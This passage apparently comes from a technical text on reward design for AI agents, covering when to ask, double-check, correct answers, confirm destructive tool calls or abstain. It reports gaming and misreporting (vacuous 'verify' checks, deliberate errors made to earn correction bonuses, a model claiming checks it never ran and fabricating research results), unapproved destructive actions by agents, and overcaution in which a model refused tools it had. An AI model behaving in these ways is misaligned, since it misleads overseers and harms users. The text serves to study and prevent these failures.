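GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout had similar success rates at understanding users, but GPT-4.1 needed far less interaction. GPT-4.1's net value almost matched that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a clearly higher success rate. Ta and colleagues also scaled regret so that 0 matches the reference strategy and 1 matches the best immediate answer. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.97, so its questions gained almost nothing over the best immediate answer once the burden of asking them was subtracted.

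The benchmark also shows that testing only with cooperative users can miss large differences between models. Qwen 3.5 Flash and another model, Llama 4 Maverick, had nearly identical net values with cooperative users (0.566 and 0.565). With vague users, Qwen fell to 0.433 and Maverick only to 0.529. With users who contradicted themselves, Qwen scored 0.400 and Maverick 0.490.

The ranking depends on how much a correct interpretation is worth relative to the text needed to reach it. *RegretBench* gives every misunderstanding a loss of 1, whether the agent would recommend the wrong product or delete the wrong folder. K2-Think V2 understood users slightly more often than Qwen 3.5 Flash, but it used so much more text that a correct interpretation would have to be worth about 140 times as much for K2-Think to rank higher. That value is far too high for ordinary factual questions. But when a deletion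 could destroy two days of work, a trainer should replace the 1 with a loss that reflects the actual stakes before deciding which model asks too much.

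## Paying for double-checking by rule

An AI system can double-check too much, just as it can ask too many clarifying questions, so a trainer needs to know how much a check helps before rewarding it with a rule-based bonus. The hard part is writing a rule that rewards useful checks and not actions that only look like them.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose correct work is worth 1 and wrong work is worth 0. Let e be the chance that the agent's first version contains an error, and d the chance that a check finds and fixes an error that is there. Let f be the chance of a false alarm, in which the agent "corrects" work that was right and makes it wrong. If each check costs c, the average gain from checking is

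gain = e × d − (1 − e) × f − c

This is the earlier rule, p × L > c, with the harm from false alarms added to the cost. With an error rate of 5%, a detection rate of 60%, false alarms on 1% of correct work and a cost of 0.01, the gain is

0.05 × 0.6 − 0.95 × 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.0105

Checking is therefore barely worthwhile. A trainer would need about 2,800 rollouts with the check and as many without it for the difference in average reward to reach twice its standard error. In GRPO with groups of 8, about two thirds of the groups would contain no wrong answers, and in those groups normalization would turn the 0.01 deduction for checking into a full-sized penalty.

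The incentive also fades as the policy's first attempts improve:

| Error rate of first attempts | Gain from checking |
|---|---|
| 20% | +0.102 |
| 10% | +0.041 |
| 5% | +0.011 |
| 3.3% | 0.000 |
| 2% | −0.008 |

If the agent makes errors on only 2% of its training tasks and each is worth 1, training should discourage the check. But training tasks are often easier than users' tasks. If the same agent makes errors on 10% of users' tasks, training has removed a habit that would gain those users 0.041 per task.

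Higher stakes make checking worthwhile at lower error rates, but only up to a point. If the penalty for wrong work is 5 instead of 1, checking is worthwhile even at a 2% error rate, because the benefit grows and the time spent doesn't. But the harm from false alarms grows too. Below an error rate of about 1.6%, the agent breaks more correct work than it repairs, so checking isn't justified however high the stakes are. The agent then needs a more accurate check, and a bonus for checking more often would do harm.

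### From a written rule to a reward

OpenAI developed an early version of rule-based bonuses for a different purpose, teaching a chatbot which requests to refuse and how. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe four steps:

1. The people responsible for the chatbot's behavior write a policy in plain language.
2. Researchers break it into statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". They also specify which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable.
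3. A grading model reads each reply and estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. The trainer multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the usual reward.

The total reward for a reply is then

total = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where φ is a number from the grading model and w is its weight. The researchers broke the policy up because language models judge a narrow question more accurately than a long policy. Even so, the grader's size mattered a great deal. The largest grader agreed with the researchers' own labels 93.6% of the time, and the next largest only 74.8%.

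In a human evaluation, the model trained with rules avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of replies and wrongly refused 3.0% of acceptable requests. A model trained on human ratings avoided unsafe content in every reply but wrongly refused 15.3% of acceptable requests. An earlier version of this model had refused every acceptable request in the test, because the raters' data contained too few low-scored examples of needless refusals. A rule for checking likewise needs low-scored examples of needless checks.

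Some rules for checking, such as "the agent ran the tests after its last edit", need only a program to grade them. Others, such as "the tests cover the case the user asked about", need a grading model. A trainer can also derive rules from each tool's declared effects, which matters most for limiting overuse. The trainer should set the weight for checking from the gain formula. Mu and colleagues mostly fitted their weights so that better replies scored higher than worse ones by a fixed margin, which again leaves out the stakes.

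In 2025 and 2026, developers extended this approach to rubrics, which are checklists for a particular task or type of task. A grading model marks each item, and the reward depends on how many items the answer satisfies. This can reward work with no single correct answer, but it also rewards length. OpenAI found this with HealthBench, a rubric-based test of medical answers. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers were about 45% longer. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 57.7. An agent in training could exploit a checklist in the same way, by adding a line about verification for every item.

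A rubric also depends on a reliable grader, and unreliable grading is a greater risk when the policy grades itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trains a single model to write answers and mark them against a checklist. Because both skills share the same parameters, training can raise the reward just by making the marking more lenient. Training the model on correctly marked examples didn't fully prevent this, so the method also penalizes the model for approving answers from a set of failing ones.

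### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A bonus can help the agent learn faster, but it can also change which behavior earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to get the first effect without the second. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

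F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole rollout add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If every final state has a potential of 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Adding the same constant to every policy's reward can't change which policy is best. The potentials also cancel when γ is below 1, because the trainer discounts each extra reward by the number of steps before it.

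Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the trainer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Riding back and forth then earns 1 point per round trip, so the bicycle scores more by never arriving. With a potential, each step back also loses the 3 points that a step forward adds, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus. Researchers had already seen the problem in an experiment where a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

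Suppose an agent is writing a report. The trainer gives a draft a potential of 0.05 if the agent has checked it since the last edit, and 0 otherwise. The first check earns 0.05 and a second earns nothing. Editing the draft again or submitting it takes the 0.05 back. The agent gets quick feedback for checking, but checking raises its total reward only if it improves the report.

If each check earns a flat bonus of 0.05, the agent keeps that bonus. Each further check loses 0.01 for time and at most 0.01 for false alarms, leaving a gain of at least 0.03, so the best policy is to keep checking forever. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that giving a bonus only once stops this accumulation but can still change which behavior scores best. With a one-time bonus, the agent here would still check work that it had no reason to doubt. The same thing happens if the trainer forgets to set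 the potential of submitted reports to 0, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires for all tasks of finite length. Without that step, a report submitted after a check would keep its 0.05.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, adding a potential is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the trainer knows more about the task. But it doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, adding a potential has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. The potential works as a hint, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad hint can slow learning without limit.

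In ordinary GRPO, all the rollouts in a group begin in the same state, so their potential-based bonuses have the same total, and subtracting the group average removes the hint. The trainer therefore needs a method that assigns credit to individual steps. *PGPO* (2026) does this by estimating potentials from groups of rollouts that share a state, then using the change in potential at each step to adjust the advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also treats reward normalization as a feature of modern training that can affect the original guarantee.

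A potential is the right choice when the task reward counts the damage from errors correctly but arrives too late. If the reward leaves out part of the damage, the best policy under it checks too little, and a potential leaves that policy unchanged. The trainer then has to change the best policy by adding a flat bonus equal to the missing value. Suppose an error does 5 units of harm to the user but reduces the reward by only 1. With the earlier detection and false-alarm rates, the missing value of a check is 4 × (0.03 − 0.0095) = 0.082 at an error rate of 5%. At 2% it is about 0.009, so a bonus that was right early in training would later be about nine times too large.

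### Rewarding a corrected answer

A more selective bonus rewards a second look only if it improves the answer. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SCoRe that uses such a bonus. A model solves a math problem, receives an instruction saying its solution might contain an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether or not the first solution was right.

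The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash as percentages of all 500 problems. The middle row is for a version trained to imitate examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one.

| Version | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
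| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

When the original model took a second look at its answers, it repaired about 10% of its errors (d in the formula) but spoiled 30% of its correct answers (f), so its accuracy fell by 11.2 points. SCoRe raised d to about 15% and cut f to about 2%, so accuracy rose by 4.4 points from the first answer to the second. All but 1.2 points of this 15.6-point improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. A bonus for checking more often would have made the original model worse.

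Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach the model to correct its mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow. The model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which earns as much reward on the training problems as correcting a mistake.

SCoRe has two stages. The first rewards the second answer while keeping the first one close to what the original model would have written, so that the model learns to treat them separately. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁) to the second, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplemented the method, set α to 10. The totals are then:

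| First answer | Second answer | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, the gain from the first answer to the second fell from 4.4 points to 2.6, and without the first stage it fell to 2.2. The method produced a larger gain on programming problems. A version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained on one set of these problems scored 52.4% on its first attempt at a different set and 64.6% on its second, while the original model gained 3 points.

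### Rewarding an accurate verdict

A trainer can also reward the agent for judging its work correctly, whether or not it then improves the work. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trust, But Verify* with a method called RISE. The model solves a math problem, then receives its own solution in a new prompt and predicts the score that an answer-checking program gave that solution. A correct prediction earns the same reward as a correct solution. The researchers trained the model on both tasks at once, with one verification prompt for every eight problems.

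The table compares RISE with the same training on solving alone, averaged over five sets of math problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Problems solved, solving only | Problems solved, RISE | Correct verdicts, solving only | Correct verdicts, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

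The verdicts improved far more than the solutions, but they are less impressive than they look. The smallest model solves only 24.4% of the problems, so calling every answer wrong would give 75.6% correct verdicts if all its answers were in the required format. The largest model did learn something about its own work, since always answering "wrong" would give it at most 57.1% correct verdicts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, removed this shortcut by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so giving the same verdict every time is right only half the time. They also trained some models only to judge solutions, with no reward for solving problems. These models solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve. The two 7-billion-parameter versions solved 38.4% and 38.9%, but the one trained to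 judge used about a quarter as much text. Training only on solving did little to improve judgment. When the smallest models judged another model's solutions, training on solving raised their accuracy from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training on verdicts raised it to 62.3%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to fewer "fake" checks, in which a model appears to review its reasoning but almost never changes its answer. They got the best results by combining the two kinds of training, either teaching judgment first or alternating between judging and solving. *FABSVer* (2026) describes such joint training as the typical approach.

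Math problems have known answers, so a program can determine whether a solution is right. For a research draft or a change to a customer's account, the trainer first has to find out whether the work was right. The models also judged their solutions because they were prompted to. These experiments therefore show that training can make checks more accurate, but not that an agent will decide to check when it should.

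### Looking for reasons an action is wrong

Much of a check's value depends on what the agent looks for. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the total and the guest list on the invitation, but one guest canceled by message, so the split is still wrong. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* to introduce BLACKSWAN, a procedure in which the agent looks for evidence against an action before carrying it out.

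BLACKSWAN applies only to actions that change something, such as sending a payment, and has three steps:

1. The agent predicts what this particular action will accomplish.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and ties each one to a part of the code it is about to run. It has to finish the list before looking at any new evidence.
3. It tests each suspicion using what it has already seen or by looking things up, without changing anything. If the evidence confirms even one, the agent withholds the action and drafts another.

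The researchers tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. The open model Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% of the harder tasks with no verification and 84.7% with BLACKSWAN. ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence supporting an action, reached 63.5% in the researchers' reimplementation and 69.8% in its original paper. On a simulated shopping site, BLACKSWAN raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

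They changed the direction of the search and the timing of the list separately to see which part of the procedure mattered. The table shows the percentage of harder AppWorld tasks the model completed with extended reasoning switched off.

| What the agent looks for | List written before testing | Concerns formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the action is wrong | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| Evidence that the action is right | 76.0 | 72.6 |

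Looking for faults added only 0.1 points when the agent could form its concerns during testing. If an agent chooses its concerns while it gathers evidence, it can pick the ones it expects to dismiss. Writing down its concerns before testing prevents this, much as scientists register a hypothesis before collecting data.

On three of the four models tested, agents using the procedure completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as without verification, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The procedure can't settle what an ambiguous request means, and the researchers suggest that the agent ask the user when the same suspicion keeps returning. They didn't train the model to follow the procedure, but the format would suit training because the agent records each suspicion before it learns the result. A rule could reward the agent for suspicions that turn out to be true and matter to the task, and give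 nothing for a long list of unlikely ones.

### Checks that could not fail

If the trainer rewards checking, the easiest response is a check that always passes. Liu and colleagues give an example from the model they trained only on solving. Asked for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2, it answered 222 instead of 2220. It then wrote "Let's verify" and confirmed that 222 is even and that its digits add up to 6. Both facts are true, but they show only that 222 is divisible by 6. A rule that rewards the word "verify" would reward both this check and a real one.

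The trainer can tell them apart with planted errors. The agent receives a piece of finished work that is sound in half the cases and contains a known error in the other half, and it has to check the work without knowing which version it has. Raising an alarm earns 1 if the work is faulty and loses 1 if it is sound. Passing the work earns nothing. The average payment is then

(d − f) / 2

where d and f now refer only to raising an alarm, and not to fixing or spoiling the work. The check from the start of this section would earn (0.6 − 0.01) / 2 = 0.295. An agent that always passes the work would earn 0, as would one that always raises an alarm or guesses at random. If the check is itself a program, such as a test script, the trainer can run it on both versions automatically.

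The same difference can show whether an existing check is useful. Oh and colleagues recorded how often each method rejected the action that ends a task, which is the last chance to notice that something is missing. BLACKSWAN rejected it in 20.7% of the tasks that went on to fail and 2.9% of those that succeeded, a difference of 17.8 percentage points. ACCORD rejected it more often in tasks that succeeded (4.1%) than in those that failed (1.8%).

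Planted errors should resemble the ones the policy makes now. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to judge solutions saved from a different policy, it became much less accurate at judging its own. Kumar and colleagues found that training a model to correct a fixed set of old mistakes made it better at repairing those mistakes and worse at repairing new ones. An agent trained on swapped digits will learn to find swapped digits, so the trainer should take most of the errors from the policy's own recent failures. But half of real work isn't faulty, so the agent also needs ordinary tasks in which time spent checking lowers its reward.

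### Errors made in order to be corrected

A bonus for corrections gives an agent an incentive to make mistakes it can fix. With α = 10, a SCoRe rollout that goes from wrong to right has a total reward of 11, while one that is right both times has 2. An agent rewarded by the total would do best to make an obvious mistake and then fix it. For example, a coding agent could leave out a bracket, run the tests, and put it back.

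SCoRe avoids rewarding deliberate mistakes by crediting each answer only with its own reward. The first answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and gets no share of the bonus that follows. Ordinary GRPO would give a deliberate mistake as much credit as the repair.

The bonus is α times the change in correctness, which resembles a difference in potential, but the agent keeps the potential at the end, so the terms don't cancel. If the trainer also subtracted α when the agent introduced an error, making and then fixing the error would earn nothing overall. This is hard in practice because the trainer would have to spot each error when the agent made it.

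A simpler fix is to reward only checks that distinguish good work from bad, and to measure this on work the agent can't influence. The trainer can draw both the sound and the faulty versions from earlier rollouts and give a reward of (d − f) / 2 as before. The reward for the agent's own task depends on the final result and the time taken, so a deliberate mistake earns no bonus and wastes time.

Rewarding accurate verdicts on the current task is less safe, because an agent can make an error on purpose and then easily recognize it. Suppose the agent judges its honest work correctly 90% of the time and its deliberate errors 100% of the time. If the trainer rewards only the corrected result and adds a bonus b for each accurate verdict, a deliberate error raises the agent's expected reward by 0.1 × b. The trainer can remove most of this incentive by also rewarding a correct first version.

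### Claims of checks that never took place

It is easier for an agent to say it checked its work than to check it. If a rater sees only the final message, the claim alone earns as much reward as a real check. GPT-5.6 Sol's false claim about the equation in the research draft was an example. OpenAI found that Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in simulated ChatGPT conversations. But OpenAI still saw Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results in its own employees' coding work, where agents run for longer.

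Reading the model's reasoning isn't always enough to catch this. In tests with broken tools, OpenAI found cases in which Sol planned in its reasoning to disclose the failure, but then presented unverified work as finished in its final answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases.

A rule that rewards double-checking should require evidence from the tool log, which the software running the agent writes and the agent can't edit. A program can match each claimed check to a command in the log, then confirm that the command ran after the last change to the work and that its output supports the claim. A claim that "all tests pass" should get no reward if the agent edited the code after the last test run.

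In the research-draft case, even a complete log could have misled the trainer. The script set the result to the expected answer, so the log could show that it ran without errors and printed the right number. To expose this, the trainer would have to change the integral and rerun the script, which would print the same number even though a real calculation would give a different one. Planting an error lets the trainer test whether a check could have failed, whereas the log only shows that the check took place.

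Some claims need a person or a stronger model to examine them, which is too expensive for every rollout. If the trainer examines a fraction a of the claims and pays a bonus b for those that pass, a false claim loses money on average only if the penalty for being caught is greater than

b × (1 − a) / a

If the trainer examines one claim in ten, the penalty for a false one has to be more than nine times the bonus. An agent that reports "I have not verified this" should get neither the bonus nor the penalty, so that admitting a missing check earns more on average than inventing one.

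## Keeping the behavior to the cases that call for it

A bonus for a careful habit can make the agent use it where it isn't worth the time. In the folder example (c = 1 minute, L = 1,000 minutes), confirming is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong path is above 0.1%. If the trainer adds a bonus b for each confirmation, the agent earns more by confirming whenever

p × L + b > c, or equivalently p > (c − b) / L

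A bonus of 0.9 lowers the threshold to 0.1 / 1,000, or 0.01%. With a bonus above 1, the agent should always ask, even about a scratch folder it just created.

Suppose that 90 of an agent's 100 deletions have a 0.05% chance of a wrong path and the other 10 have a 10% chance. The expected results are:

| Training | Questions | Minutes spent confirming | Minutes lost to wrong deletions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
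| No bonus | 10 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Bonus of 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The bonus prevents every loss but wastes 45 minutes overall.

The same bonus would be right if raters noticed only one lost folder in ten. The reward would then count a wrong path as 100 minutes on average, and the threshold would be 0.1 / 100, the correct 0.1%. A trainer who later shows raters every deleted file should remove the bonus at the same time. Potential-based shaping would not change the threshold in either case.

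### Users who approve without reading

People who see too many requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. They may then miss a wrong path, a possibility the table leaves out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked before it ran commands or changed files, and users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

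Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

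If users catch a fraction a of wrong paths, the gain from confirming is a × p × L − c. With a 1% chance of a wrong path, a user who catches every one gains 9 minutes per question. At a catch rate of 17% the gain is 0.7 minutes, and at 5% the user loses half a minute. Users who click without reading spend less than a minute, so the question may still be worth asking, but at a 5% catch rate it prevents only a twentieth of the damage. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files.

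An agent that asks about everything can also lead users to turn its questions off altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Most of the July 2026 deletions happened in a similar mode of Codex.

Anthropic now has a second model, rather than the user, review most risky actions in Claude Code. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. An earlier version blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

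Users seem to read some requests more carefully than others. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, though they may sometimes have just wanted something different. An agent may therefore get a more careful answer by presenting one plan that lists every folder it intends to delete than by asking about each folder separately.

### Charging for each question

The trainer can also subtract a penalty from the reward for each question. The penalty accounts for the question's drawbacks, including the time it takes the user and the attention the user will no longer give to later questions.

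The experiment allows a rough estimate of the second part. If the catch rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 questions, each question lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. With the usual 1% chance of a wrong path, each question then makes every later one worth 0.024 minutes less. Over 50 later questions, that loss adds up to 1.2 minutes, more than the minute spent answering.

If the penalty for asking is too large, the agent will skip questions it should ask. With a penalty of 5 minutes per question, it would delete a folder without asking when the chance of a wrong path was 0.4%, risking an average of 4 minutes of work to save 1 minute. In GRPO, the penalty keeps its intended size only if the trainer stops dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation.

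### EffectWorld's labeled tools

To decide when a question is appropriate, the trainer needs to know what each action does. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built this information into a simulated office called EffectWorld. It has 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and task lists, and each tool has one of four labels:

| Label | What the tool does | Example | Rule for the agent |
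|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates from its input alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a meeting | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email | Propose it and wait for approval |

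Each tool also has a list of the data it reads and changes, and a flag showing whether repeating a call has any further effect. For example, repeating a call to cancel an order is harmless, but repeating a call to send an email sends it again.

A program reruns the agent's recorded calls on a fresh copy of the office and checks them against these declarations. It looks for destructive calls without approval, repeated actions such as a second email, and changes to data the agent hadn't read. Because the rules come from the labels, no person or language model has to grade the run.

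The researchers trained small open models to imitate correct runs, mixed with public examples of tool use. The original Qwen3-4B made 94 destructive calls without approval in 498 office tasks, although its prompt required it to confirm irreversible actions. It asked for approval before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. After training, it completed 99% of the tasks, up from 53%, and the program found no violations. On harder office tasks, which included unfamiliar kinds of request, completion rose from 52% to about 81%.

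The trained model also respected explicit permission. It correctly handled 100% of tasks in which a user told it to cancel an event and said there was no need to ask, compared with 32% for the original model.

The labels do not measure how much a mistake would matter. Sending a lunch invitation and sending a contract are both labeled destructive, so the agent must ask before either. A trainer could use the labels to find actions that might need a question, then estimate p and L only for those.

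### Training on verified bad actions

EffectWorld can also generate mistakes automatically. Kovalenko and Redchych made 7,580 pairs, each with a good action and a bad one at the same point in a run. For some pairs, the program showed that a call was unnecessary by removing it and confirming that the result stayed the same. In others, the bad action broke a rule, for example by deleting something without approval.

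They continued training the Qwen model on these pairs with three methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the bad action, negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers it but limits how far it can fall, and DPO raises the probability of the good action relative to the bad one. A control model received the same amount of extra training on good examples only.

| Extra training | Harder office tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed | Destructive calls without approval in shopping |
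|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples only | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

The shopping tasks used tools the model had never trained on, and none of the methods led it to complete more tasks than the control. One reason is that the penalties spread to legitimate actions that resembled the bad ones. The pairs discouraged making separate calls when one call could handle several items, and after unlikelihood training the model's success at adding several products to a cart fell from 96% to 30%.

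DPO made the model more cautious. The DPO-trained model made 19 fewer unapproved destructive calls than the control but failed about 91 more of the 547 shopping tasks. This is worthwhile only if an unapproved purchase or refund does at least as much additional harm as about five ordinary failures, which is plausible for large payments but not for small ones.

### Refusals learned from public examples

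The first version of the training data made the model refuse to use its tools. Its score fell from 88.0 to 31.4 on the part of the BFCL tool-calling benchmark that tests single requests written by the benchmark's developers. Of 400 simple requests that needed a Python function, the model answered 374 without calling one. In 255 of those answers, it claimed not to have access to the tool it had just received.

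Kovalenko and Redchych traced this to stock refusals in the public examples, such as an assistant saying that it lacks a suitable tool. About 780 examples from one of the public datasets contained such phrases. The office tasks did not reveal the problem, because the model completed 99.4% of them. They then removed 1,751 public examples with refusal templates and limited the number of examples that began without a tool call. Training on the filtered data restored the score to 84.8.

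Filtering also removed examples in which declining was right. On BFCL tasks where none of the available functions were suitable, the original model correctly declined 88.8% of the time, but the model trained on filtered data did so only 75.0% of the time. For example, when asked for an external rate of return, it used a tool that calculates the internal rate of return. Trainers who try to prevent excessive refusals by deleting every refusal from the data will therefore get a model that doesn't decline often enough.

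### Asking before using unfamiliar tools

Training the model to ask for confirmation in office tasks carried over poorly to shopping tasks. The original Qwen model made only 7 destructive calls without approval in 547 shopping tasks, but after training on the filtered office examples it made 24. Overall completion rose from 74% to 83%, so a trainer looking only at that figure would have missed the problem. The trained models often paid for a product without asking, which suggests that they had learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before irreversible actions in general.

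The same thing happened in three other small models, whose unapproved destructive calls rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6, and from 2 to 39. Part of the increase may be because these models completed more tasks. Their original versions finished no more than 14% of the shopping tasks, so they had fewer chances to buy anything. This explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well, because its original version already completed most of them.

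The researchers added the labels to the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples, so that the model would rely less on names. Unapproved calls fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Renaming the tools in every example might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

The researchers tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, and larger models may generalize better. The simulated user approved every proposal it recognized, even when the proposal was to act on the wrong item.

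### Matched pairs and a third option

Matched pairs contrast asking with proceeding, but EffectWorld shows that leaving out a third option can cause trouble.

To restore the model's ability to decline, Kovalenko and Redchych added 1,500 near-misses, in which the available tools were related to the request but could not fulfill it. Correct declines on BFCL rose from 75.0% to 89.6%. But unapproved destructive calls in the shop rose from 24 to 64, and success on purchases fell from 32% to 7%. They suggest that the contrast between suitable and unsuitable tools sharpened the model's choice between acting and declining, but weakened its habit of asking first.

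A safer set would contain three versions of a purchase. In the first, the product is in stock but the user hasn't approved the price, so the agent should ask. In the second, the user has already approved this product at this price, so the agent should buy it. In the third, the shop doesn't sell the product, so the agent should tell the user. The trainer can then measure each kind of mistake separately.

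The trainer can also attach a bonus to only one version. Chen and colleagues avoided rewarding handovers because they feared it would teach agents to quit early, but a penalty for needless handovers would remove the incentive to do so. If a quarter of tasks are impossible, and a correct handover earns 1 while a needless one loses 1/3, then an agent that always quits averages zero (0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3), and trying becomes the better strategy.

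### Scoring rules for abstention

A needless handover and an unnecessary "I don't know" pose the same scoring problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave none.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). If the model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

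q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q > t, so abstaining pays only below the stated confidence. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

In the folder example, deleting without asking saves 1 minute compared with confirming if the folder is the right one, and loses 999 minutes if it is the wrong one. Setting t / (1 − t) to 999 gives t = 0.999. The agent should skip the question only when it is more than 99.9% sure of the path, which matches the earlier threshold of a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

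Stating the rule in a prompt may not be enough. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained would have.

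Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point. The threshold had little effect even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right.

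Training one of the models on examples with different thresholds didn't make it follow new thresholds consistently. Moon also tried applying the threshold in software, using the model's estimate of whether its answer was right. This guarantees that the number of questions answered never increases as the threshold rises, but the estimates have to be accurate. When Moon adjusted the estimates using one set of questions and applied the same adjustment to another, the software scored worse at the 75% threshold than simply offering the model the option to abstain.

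Putting the penalty in the reward is therefore safer than relying on a number in the prompt. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which training models for one fixed penalty worked better at high penalties than applying a threshold from outside. But an agent's actions carry different stakes, so the trainer would have to vary the penalty with the action.

### A confirmation policy the deployer can change

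The right threshold also depends on who uses the agent. A hobbyist may not want to approve every email, while a law firm may insist on it. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to follow OpenAI's own policy for high-risk actions and a written confirmation policy that each product's developer can change. OpenAI can update its policy quickly when it finds a problem, without retraining the model.

In July 2026 OpenAI published these scores for asking users to confirm actions while operating a computer:

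| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
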